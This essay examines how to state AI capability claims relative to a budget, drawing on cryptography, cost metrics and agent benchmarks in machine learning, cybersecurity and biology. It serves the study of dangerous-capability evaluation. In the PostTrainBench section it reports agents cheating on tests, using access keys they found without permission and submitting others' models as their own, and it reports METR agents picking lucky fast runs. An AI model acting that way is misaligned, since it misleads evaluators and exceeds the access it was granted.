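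David Lewis used Finnish to make a different point in "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976). He wrote that he can speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because his larynx and nervous system allow it. But he also wrote that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he can't speak Finnish. Lewis saw no contradiction, because to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. His speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not if we also include the fact that he never learned the language.

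Whether "GPT-5.4 can play chess at a 1900 level" is true also depends on which facts are considered. It is true if the model has an ordinary computer and an afternoon to write a chess engine, but false if it has to choose moves without one. Neither reading is a mistake, but a person who hears only the sentence can't tell which one the speaker means. The unlimited view ignores how much computation is available, what anyone knows and who is paying. Without those facts, little is left to rule out a model's ability to do a dangerous task.

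### The outer limit

The unlimited notion still excludes tasks that are impossible whatever the model builds. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some codes are also impossible to break from the encrypted text alone, though a rich attacker might bribe someone who has the key. If the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses it, the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well. Universal search doesn't help, because no check can tell the right message from the wrong ones.

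An inability claim based on a limit like this would be extremely strong, and would hold for every future model as well as current ones. But such a limit rules out few of the harms that worry developers and governments. Every year people find new programs that exploit software flaws, and a dangerous pathogen violates no law of nature. Under the unlimited view, an evaluator would have to reject the inability claim for tasks like these both for Astra, which OpenAI rates as a critical cyber risk, and for any much weaker model that can write a short program.

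## The view that capability is relative to a stated budget

The intermediate view includes the tools a model could build, but only those it could build with limited resources. A full statement of it might read:

> A model *M* has constructive capability for a task *T* at budget *r* if, starting with the free resources available on a stated date and using at most *r* in further resources, *M* produces a system that does *T* with probability at least *p* and needs at most *c* to run.

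Free resources are the tools, public datasets and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run) that were available at little or no cost on that date. The budget *r* covers the build cost, which is what it takes to make the system once. The run cost is what it takes to use the system each time. No published source seems to contain the whole definition, but cryptographers and AI evaluators have used most of its parts.

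Acher's chess engines are an example. If *T* is playing at a 1900 rating, the build cost is what he spent on coding agents plus his own time, and the run cost is the processor time an engine uses in a game. His results don't determine *p*, because only the strongest engines reached 1900.

### Why the definition has so many parts

If the budget limited only the resources for building a solution, or only those for running it, nearly every model would again be capable of nearly everything. With no limit on running, a model could pass by writing universal search in a few minutes. With no limit on building, it could pass with an enormous table of ready answers that is quick to consult but that nobody could ever compile.

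The probability *p* excludes lucky guesses. A program that prints random characters has a minute chance of printing a working exploit, but nobody would call that an ability to write exploits. Luck can affect both building a tool and running it. Suppose one project has an even chance of producing a perfect tool and otherwise fails, while another always produces a tool that works half the time. Both have *p* = 0.5. But three runs give the second project an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success, while the first project's chance stays at 50 per cent because its tool either always works or never does. If users are likely to run a tool more than once, evaluators should report the chance of building a working tool separately from the chance that the tool works on a given run.

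A budget also has to specify access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term *affordances* for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. However well an agent writes, it can't contact anyone by email if it has no means of sending one. An agent that can open cloud accounts may be able to give itself more computers, so a limit on computing power means little unless the budget also lists the agent's permissions.

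Even with all these limits, evaluators need to compare a positive result with the no-model baseline, which is what the same actor could achieve with the same budget and free resources but without the model.

Under this definition, a larger budget can never remove a capability, because the builder can leave the extra money unspent. A model that can't do *T* at $1,000 can't do it at $100 either, but it may be able to at $10,000. A claim that a model cannot do *T* is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget *r*.

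Comparing budgets is harder when they have several parts. In *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a budget is a list of separate limits, including one for the use of outside tools, and an agent respects the budget only if it stays within all of them. If one team has ten computers for a day and another has one computer for a month, neither budget is larger in every part, so one team's failure doesn't prove that the other would fail.

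### Limits on attackers in cryptography

Cryptographers have made inability claims with explicit budgets since at least the 1990s. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) discusses the claim that an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks cannot break AES-CBC-MAC with probability more than 2^−20, or about one in a million. AES-CBC-MAC uses the standard cipher AES to authenticate messages. In the usual notation, a scheme is (*q*, *t*, *ε*)-secure if no attack using at most *q* queries and time *t* succeeds with probability above *ε*. Such a scheme can still be broken, since an attacker might guess the key.

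Bernstein and Lange criticize these definitions for counting the resources needed to run an attack but not those needed to find it. In the original 1994 version, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway counted only running time. This allowed an attack that looks up the right key in a sorted table of all 2^128 AES keys, each stored next to an output it produces. They later also counted the program's length, which includes the size of such a table.

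This correction wasn't enough, as Bernstein and Lange showed with P-256, a standard elliptic curve used in public-key cryptography. Recovering a secret key from the matching public key usually takes about 2^128 steps. With a table of about 2^85 suitable points on the curve, an attack takes only about 2^86 steps and has a considerable chance of success. By the standard definition, the curve's security drops from 2^128 to about 2^86, even though compiling the table takes about 2^170 steps, some four trillion times as many as the usual attack.

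Bernstein and Lange argue that even if an attacker reused the table on 2^40 targets, about a trillion, building it would take 2^130 steps per target. That is still more than the usual method needs for a single key, so the possibility of reuse does not justify the standard definition.

Another defence is that underestimating the resources an attacker needs is always safe, because it only leads people to choose stronger systems. Bernstein and Lange reply that users have limited resources too and can't strengthen everything at once. Their example is DSA, a signature system with two adjustable sizes. If a user's resources allow at most 3,072 bits for one and 256 for the other, the standard definition would favour changing them to about 2,705 and 330. This change protects against an attack that nobody can prepare, and it reduces real security by several bits.

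A safety team with limited staff has a similar problem. Suppose anyone can get a dangerous tool out of one model with an hour of prompting, while another model would produce it only after years of searching for the right prompt. A team that treats every possible prompt as already known will rate the two models equally dangerous, and may spend its time on the wrong one.

Some cryptographers still put no limit on the attacker's preparation, but limit how much information from it the attacker can use. In *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, an attacker prepares in advance and keeps at most *S* bits of "advice" for the attack itself. Such a guarantee is strong because it holds however long the preparation took. But limiting the length of prompts would do little to improve claims about AI models, since a few lines can describe a software flaw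 that took a team a year to find.

Bernstein and Lange's remedy is close to the budgeted definition of capability. In it, a program B prints another program, A, which carries out the attack. The insecurity of a system is the highest probability of success that any pair of B and A can reach within limits on the size of B, the resources used to run B and the resources used to run A. In AI terms, B is the builder and A is the tool, so the two resource limits correspond to *r* and *c*. The probability covers the random choices of both B and A, because otherwise the best B would be a tiny program that prints random bits. The size limit keeps B from simply containing a copy of A.

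That size limit is hard to apply to a language model, whose parameters take up far more space than most tools it might write. Bernstein and Lange justify the limit on the grounds that people find real attacks, and a person is a rather small computer by the standards of codebreaking. They concede that many people working together have already produced gigabytes of software. For AI models, it makes more sense to limit what someone adds to the model. Whatever the parameters already encode belongs to *M*, and everything else must come from the free resources or count against *r*.

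Bernstein and Lange also consider longer chains, in which a program prints a larger program that prints a still larger one. An agent that trains a second model to write a tool is such a chain. It needs no special rule as long as *r* includes all the resources used along the way.

### Paying for prompts and training recipes

The budget must also cover the search for a good prompt, scaffolding or training recipe. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives a general formula that helps to show why. It treats a system's expected quality *Q* on a given kind of task as a function of its resource budgets *b*, the mechanisms *s* for using them, and the information *I* available to it:

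*Q* = *g*(*b*, *s*; *I*)

An evaluator who fixes *b* but picks the best *s* and *I* after seeing the results leaves much of the work out of the budget. Suppose the evaluator tries 30 prompts in runs that cost $20 each, and one prompt leads to a working tool. Reporting that the model built the tool for $20 would be misleading, because the evaluator spent $600, plus the time it took to write 30 prompts.

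A simple rule is to give the model a plain description of the task and count any further help against the budget. The count includes failed prompts, discarded training runs and human work such as Hogarth's design decisions for Sable. If someone later publishes the successful prompt, it may no longer count against the budget from that date. The model would then have the same capability at a smaller budget.

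Whether this preparation is worth its cost depends on how often someone will use the result. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguish the fixed cost of optimising an agent for a task, for instance by improving its prompt, from the variable cost of each run. With fixed cost *F* and variable cost *V*, the total cost of *n* runs is *F* + *nV*.

In a test on questions that an agent had to answer by finding the right Wikipedia pages, an automatic search for cheaper prompts and settings cut the variable cost by 53 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 41 per cent for Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions. Such an investment would be negligible for a fraudster with a million targets but would never pay off for an attacker with only one.

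### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose each attempt by an agent to build a certain tool costs $20 and has a 5 per cent chance of success. The attempts are independent, and anyone can see at once whether a tool works.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the cost of an attempt by its probability of success to get the expected cost of one success. For a $20 attempt with a 5% chance of success, that is $400. Cryptographers use a similar ratio for attacks, *t*/*ε*, the running time divided by the probability of success. Galbraith lists it as "work factor" in *Security levels in cryptography*.

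When the expected cost is $400, a budget of $400 may not be enough. It pays for 20 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With $100 the chance is about 23 per cent, and with $1,000 it is about 92 per cent. If the definition requires *p* = 0.9, the model has the capability only with a budget of at least $900, which pays for 45 attempts.

If checking whether a tool works costs another $10, each attempt costs $30 and the expected cost rises to $600. A budget of $1,000 then pays for only 33 attempts, and the chance of success falls to about 82 per cent. At *p* = 0.9, the model no longer has the capability at $1,000, although it builds tools as well as before.

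Without any check, the extra attempts would be useless to someone who can use only one tool. They could buy 50 tools for $1,000, and two or three would probably work, but a tool picked at random would still have only a 5 per cent chance of working. An unreliable check helps, but if it passes every working tool and also one in ten of the others, only about 34 per cent of the tools that pass will work, however many attempts the budget allows.

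Bernstein and Lange describe a similar effect in two attacks on AES. In one, the attacker can tell whether the attack has found the key, and can vary it and try again if it hasn't. Doubling the resources therefore almost doubles the chance of success. The other attack doesn't allow this check, and doubling its chance of success takes four times the resources.

Real attempts may also not be independent. An average success rate of 5 per cent across 20 different tools could mean that the model always builds one and never builds the other 19, in which case repeated attempts won't help. Kapoor and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a model that writes programs for coding competitions. Its accuracy was close to zero with one try, over 15 per cent with 1,000 and over 30 per cent with a million. If every problem had the same chance of success on every try, and the model could always recognise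 a correct program, 15 per cent after 1,000 tries would imply almost 100 per cent after a million.

Erol and colleagues measure a new model's value by how much it lowers the expected cost of the cheapest available option, which may be a human expert. If a programmer would reliably build the invented tool for $300, a model that builds it for an expected $400 has no value on this measure.

### When more spending keeps helping

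An evaluator can plot the chance of success, or some other score, against the amount spent and summarise the curve in a single number. That number could be the score at a fixed level of spending, the spending needed to reach a fixed score, or the score at the plateau, where further spending brings little or no gain.

The first two depend on the point the evaluator chooses. Suppose Model A is the model from the worked example, with free checking, and each attempt by Model B costs $200 and has a 60 per cent chance of success.

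| Budget | Model A's chance of success | Model B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 23% | 0% |
| $200 | 40% | 60% |
| $400 | 64% | 84% |
| $1,000 | 92% | 99% |

Model A is better at $100, but Model B is better from $200 upwards, so their ranking depends on the budget. Comparing how much each model must spend to reach a fixed score has the same problem, because the ranking then depends on the score chosen. Model A needs less money for a 20 per cent chance of success ($100 against $200), but Model B needs less for a 90 per cent chance ($600 against $900).

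The score at the plateau would avoid this choice, but evaluators don't always reach a plateau. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores changed with the number of tokens used. They tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven sets of tasks, though they didn't run every model on every set. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, raising it from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

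They counted a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points, which corresponds to less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models tested on TerminalBench, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. For these models, the score at the highest budget tested is a lower bound on what they could achieve with a larger budget.

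A small gain in score can still reflect a steep rise in performance if the budget grew only slightly. On TerminalBench, raising the limit from about 7.3 million tokens to 10 million, an increase of little more than a third, added only 1.3 points. At the same pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, but the curve alone isn't enough to establish whether that pace would continue so far.

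The reason a curve is flat matters. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Mythos Preview plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed a large share of the steps. Time limits and caps on the number of turns can also flatten a curve artificially.

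These experiments also show that extra budget helps more when a model can check its answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers. This added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests, especially HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. Extra budget can therefore make the result worse if the builder can't recognise the best version so far and keep it.

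McFadyen and colleagues didn't ask agents to build tools in advance, and a curve for tool-building might look different. The agent that needed 20 hours to build its tool would score zero until it finished, then 100 per cent. An evaluator who stopped after ten hours might mistake the flat stretch for a plateau.

### Budgets that evaluators can test

Evaluators can test a claim directly only if the budget is stated in units they can measure and is small enough to spend in full. They also need to spend it more than once, because one project gives little evidence about *p*. Twenty projects at $1,000 each would cost $20,000, which a large laboratory can afford. Goemans and colleagues' best-resourced attacker has a budget of $1 billion, which nobody is likely to test in this way, so claims about that attacker have to be extrapolated from smaller budgets.

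*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a test that comes close to the definition, because it examines whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. Each agent gets one data-centre graphics processor, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. It has internet access, except to certain prohibited resources, and may call one named OpenAI model. One budget limits the use of that model, including the calls that run the agent itself, so the agent's own reasoning counts against it. Another budget limits the total time, and the test stops when either runs out. These limits are all easy to measure.

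The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* know that they have a budget and can look up how much they have used. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on attacking and defending computer systems, the main limit is a sum of money, but the agents don't know what it is. This lets evaluators use one long run to plot what an agent had achieved at each level of spending. But it is a poor way to test tool-building, because an agent that doesn't know it has 20 hours has little reason to start on a tool that takes 20 hours to build. If it expects only two hours, it would be right not to start.

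### Is the choice of budget arbitrary?

A critic may object that nothing about a model makes $1,000 a better limit than $900 or $2,000. In the worked example, a model with a budget of $880 has an 89.5 per cent chance of success, so it fails the test at *p* = 0.9, while the same model with $900 passes. It seems odd to say that the extra $20 gave the model a new capability.

The exact cut-off has no special meaning, as the objection says, but every test already has a budget because evaluators have to stop at some point. If they don't state it, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of the computing power used and stating the test conditions. Readers who can see the whole curve will know that capability is nearly the same at $880 and $900 but differs more between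 $100 and $1,000.

The part of the curve that matters for a release decision depends on whom the developer is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets about misuse by people with few resources. For example, a test that stops at $100 can't support an inability claim about the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template, who can spend $1,000.

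A developer could still abuse the freedom to choose a budget by testing the model at several and announcing only that it "cannot do *T*" at the largest one where it failed. The claim would be true but would omit a success at a slightly larger budget. To prevent this, the developer should fix *r*, *c* and *p* before the test and publish the results for every budget it tried.

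## How far the things models build exceed the models themselves

Stating a budget and testing against it is wasted work if models rarely build anything that changes whether they are judged safe. A defender of the narrow view could accept the budgeted definition and still ignore it for that reason. In chess, models build systems that play far better than they do, but chess is an unusually easy field to build in. The best evidence outside chess comes from machine learning, where researchers have given agents fixed budgets and scored what they produced. There is less evidence from biology, where the stakes are higher.

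For each result, it matters how the tool compares with both the model that built it and the no-model baseline. Acher's engines play much better than the models that wrote them but much worse than Stockfish, so withholding the models would not have prevented anyone from getting a strong chess engine.

### Agents that train small models

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do the post-training. Each agent got a small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Four base models and seven tests made 28 combinations. The agents had to find their own data and write their own code.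 They were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model, and a run that broke these rules received the original base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a four-billion-parameter model to write short programs. It started with about 203,000 examples, ran out of time partway through training, and tried again with 20,000. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the small model's score had risen from zero to 37 per cent. Using Opus cost $4.62, and the GPU cost up to about $30 more.

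In the first round of tests, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' weighted average score only from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, while the official post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1. The untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples, which makes the agent's gain less impressive.

Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results for the same tests, also with ten hours on one GPU, and some appear below next to the earlier ones. Function calling means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

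| Who did the post-training | Weighted average | Function calling | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 69.5% | 7.5% | 26.4% |
| TrainExplorer agents, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 92.0% | 78.5% | 11.4% | 34.7% |
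| The models' developers | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 29.2% | 70.2% |

Part of the improvement came from scaffolding. The TrainExplorer system splits the work between several agents and gives them a library drawn from more than 300 research papers. GLM-5.2, the model it used, reached 31.7 per cent with the standard Claude Code scaffolding. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent by giving it ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. People supplied some of the expertise in both systems. Small differences between these scores mean little, because GPT-5.4 with ordinary scaffolding scored 19.0, 20.2 and 23.2 per cent in three different papers.

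On function calling, agents now do better than a model's own developers. Rank and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, against 67 for Google's own version. They warn against reading too much into this, since Google was making a general assistant and the agent was preparing the model for a single test. That is a fair caution about comparing engineering skill, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who needs one narrow tool won't care if it is bad at everything else.

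These experiments still don't show a gap like the one in chess. Rank and colleagues compared the trained models with official small models, not with the agents that trained them, and the agents would almost certainly have done better on most of the tests. For instance, frontier models make few mistakes in school arithmetic, while the small models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol got three in ten problems wrong. The user mainly gains independence. A small model on a home computer costs little to run, and no company can monitor it or switch it off.

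A small model can sometimes match much larger ones on a narrow task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters rivalled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction (finding the relationships described in a text, such as who is married to whom). However, the large models had no worked examples and too short an output limit for extended reasoning. People trained the small models, so the result doesn't show that any agent has trained a specialist better than itself, but it makes it plausible that one could.

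Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated. They trained on the test questions, generated data without permission using access keys they had found, or downloaded an official post-trained model and submitted it as their own. Downloading the official model isn't evidence that an agent can build one, just as downloading Stockfish isn't evidence that it can build a chess engine.

Agents can also train models from scratch, though only very small ones on budgets like these. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), scores depended mostly on how much useful computation each agent got out of a fixed allowance. The five best entries used between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, and no other valid entry used more than 6.7 × 10^19. GPT-6.1 Sol started training earliest and used the most computation, but its model scored 13.33, where lower is better, against 12.77 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12.89 for Opus 5.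 One reason may be that it chose the size of its model before measuring how fast the hardware ran.

### Improving on what experts have already built

The official small models are an undemanding standard for function calling, since nobody had optimised them for that alone. It is much harder to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants have to reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, but they can change almost anything about how the model learns. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

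In a study published in July 2026, METR (2026) tested six models, starting from the next record of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 GPUs for experiments. METR wanted to find each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a 1 per cent speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

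The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final versions again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and these agents had been selecting runs that happened to be fast. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

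The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and judged that roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data. Others were tuned so closely to the accuracy target that a slight change in conditions could break them.

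METR's dollar figures are rough. If a 1 per cent speedup costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, more than METR spent on any run. METR also thinks its scaffolding wasted money on experiments, and the starting record already contained some improvements made by AI. The Decoder notes that the study left out newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. But the gains were small under any of these assumptions. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest cost about $250,000.

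Like Acher's chess agents, these agents could easily check their results automatically, but they still achieved little, probably because the existing code already contained most of the known methods. An agent writing a chess engine could make a lot of progress by implementing textbook techniques, whereas an agent starting from record 78 had to find something that 36 people had missed. NanoGPT is therefore a poor guide to what a model offers someone who has no tool. It is more relevant to an attacker who already has the best available tools and wants to improve on them.

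METR also notes that in earlier studies, agents generally did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones. If this pattern extends to harmful tasks, what agents can build matters most for attackers with little money. A data analyst with $1,000 can't hire experts for long, while a well-funded state can hire them for years and may gain less from an agent. But the evidence covers only agents working alone. A state's experts could also use agents, and METR did not measure how much faster they would work.

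### Research without an automatic score

Some tools would require new research, and even experts may not be able to tell whether it is going well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

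The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of two and one out of six. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as important findings. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims.

More money would probably not have helped, because both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had also told them to get reviews from other AI systems. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So feedback alone isn't enough for an agent to build something good by trial and error. An agent can use a chess rating to decide which of two versions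 to keep, but after a critical review it still has to work out what a better version would be.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffolding, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

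They also list studies in which agents beat a human baseline at tasks with an automatic score. In one, the company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over training settings for NanoGPT, and the result suggests that agents can achieve more there than the small gains METR found. A model's failure at open-ended research doesn't show that it can't build from known methods, and most tools a low-budget attacker might want would not require a publishable idea.

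### Biological tools

In biology, researchers use specialised AI models to predict and design molecules such as proteins. A language model could help someone operate or modify one of these tools, or create a new one. Operating a tool involves little or no building, so an evaluator can test that ability much like other direct capabilities. The budgeted definition is mainly needed for modifying and creating tools.

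Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied how well seven models choose and operate tools. Many models scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function. All did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which functions it required. In two case studies, agents also ran the tools. They often succeeded, but few did so consistently, and many failures came from mistakes in handling data or in working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help.

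Many of the commercial models refused to answer, or a filter blocked them, particularly when a question carried some risk. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, these cases are not evidence about ability either way. But they don't explain the weaker results on realistic projects, because models that answered almost everything also did worse on those.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (Centre for the Governance of AI), reports a small case study of modifying an existing model. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to adapt an open-weight biological model in one weekend for about $760. An expert had earlier spent several weeks on comparable work.

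The three researchers caution that although the adapted model did better on the data it had trained on, its improvement on held-out data, which it had not seen, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Code that other researchers had published in the meantime also made the job easier than it had been for the expert. Without a control group, nobody knows how far Lukosiute would have got in the same weekend without an agent, and because she had engineering experience, the result may not extend to complete beginners. Righetti and colleagues were nevertheless convinced that the agent had made the work meaningfully easier.

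The study doesn't show an increase in danger, because other public models already did better than the adapted one. Righetti and colleagues chose the task partly for that reason. As with Acher's engines, a person with an agent used few resources to make something inferior to what was already available. The result would matter more if a more capable future model relied on safeguards that were just as easy to undo, and no better public model existed.

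Righetti and colleagues forecast how agents could affect the creation of new biological models, but they don't test this experimentally. They note that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. If so few people can do this, agents might speed it up considerably. But the work depends on biological data, which can cost far more to collect than a model costs to train, and a coding agent can't make up for missing laboratory measurements.

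### Where building is likely to change a verdict

The gap between model and tool is largest where a program can score each attempt using few resources and people have already published good methods. Chess engines and function calling both meet these conditions. In function calling, each answer is either exactly right or wrong, and the agents beat the official models.

The table also shows that these conditions are not always enough. The small models that the agents trained did badly at competition mathematics, even though a program can check the answers as easily as it checks function calls. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, and ten may not be enough to teach a small model to solve hard problems. A limited budget can therefore prevent an agent from building a tool even when it knows what to do and can measure its progress.

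Software attacks are probably more like chess than open research. Much is known about how to find flaws in programs, and an attacker can try an exploit on a practice system and see at once whether it works. Evaluators should therefore take seriously the possibility that a model can write much better attack tools than its own attempts at attacks suggest. But this is an inference from other fields, and none of the experiments above measured such a gap in cybersecurity. In biology, checking whether something works still includes slow, expensive laboratory work, whatever the agent can build.

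Where a gap does exist, measurements of it soon go out of date. On *PostTrainBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent with ten GPU hours. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 36.2 per cent with the same ten hours. A developer who had based a safety margin on what Sonnet 4.5 could build would have had to widen it within about a year, even if attackers had gained no extra computing time.

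## Whether money can serve as the single measure of a budget

The agents in *PostTrainBench* had ten hours on one GPU, METR's agents had $10,000 and five days, and Hogarth had a week, a home computer and his own judgement. Ranking these budgets by size requires a common unit, and money is the obvious candidate.

### The case for money

Most of what goes into building a tool has a price. Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour, model developers charge by the token, engineers charge by the day, and many data owners sell licences. Some kinds of access are also for sale, such as a subscription to a more capable model.

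Money also makes it possible to compare people with machines. In a note on ways to measure agents, METR points out that this comparison needs a common unit, such as dollars, and that the total should include every cost, such as the experiments an agent runs as well as its tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expresses an AI's cost as a ratio of a person's cost on the same tasks. It warns that these ratios could be too favourable to AIs, because AIs may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

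A budget set in money lets the builder choose the mix of resources. Suppose a test instead allowed 800 GPU hours and eight days of engineering. A plan with 200 GPU hours and nine days of engineering would break the limits, even if it cost less. A real attacker has no reason to respect such limits and will use whatever combination is cheapest, so a test with separate limits may exclude the easiest way to build the tool.

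Finally, a single number is practical. A laboratory can stop a run when the bill reaches $10,000, and a regulator can write the same figure into a rule.

### Converting one project

In this invented project, someone uses an agent to build a specialised tool, with an engineer supervising.

| Resource | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 800 hours | $2.50 per hour | $2,000 |
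| Tokens the model reads | 500 million | $2 per million | $1,000 |
| Tokens the model writes | 100 million | $10 per million | $1,000 |
| Engineering | 8 days | $500 per day | $4,000 |
| Data licence | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$10,000** |

The total depends heavily on the assumed prices. If the engineer charges $1,500 a day, the same project costs $18,000. Even tokens don't have one price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one model had three prices at release: a launch discount from its developer, the developer's price as a comparison site recorded it, and the prices of resellers. Large customers may also have private discounts.

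An evaluator can deal with this by publishing the prices used. *WorkFactory* (2026), which compares the cost of running different models on professional tasks, uses prices recorded on 12 October 2026 and lists the price applied to each model. If a model has no matching price, the paper uses the price of another version or a common price for models of similar size. Readers can then see which differences in cost come from the models and which from the price list.

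*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that when two projects use different proportions of read and written tokens, a change in relative prices can even change which one costs more. At the prices above, the invented project spends $2,000 on tokens. Another project that reads 100 million tokens and writes 160 million would spend $1,800. If the price of written tokens rose to $15 per million, the first project would spend $2,500 and the second $2,600. A ranking in dollars therefore depends on market prices as well as on the projects themselves.

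### A precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have used money to compare attacks for decades. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) distinguishes two ways encryption systems can be equally secure. Two systems are computationally equivalent if breaking them takes the same amount of computation, and cost equivalent if the hardware needed to break them in a fixed time costs the same, even if the machines are quite different.

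Their main example was DES, a 1977 encryption standard with 56-bit keys. They described a proposed machine for finding DES keys as "[50 million, 2 days, 1980]-hardware", meaning that it would cost $50 million in 1980 and take two days. Because many processors can share a key search evenly, they estimated that a $1 million machine would take 100 days.

Lenstra and Verheul then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. By 1993, $1 million would buy about 400 times as much, cutting 100 days to about six hours. A detailed $1 million design that Mike Wiener published that year needed 3.5 hours, so the conversion worked rather well. It worked badly for 1998, when it implied that a $130,000 machine would need 4.6 hours. The machine actually built for that sum needed 112 hours. Lenstra and Verheul cite the explanation that performance wasn't proportional to budget for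 such a small project, where each doubling of the budget would have quadrupled performance.

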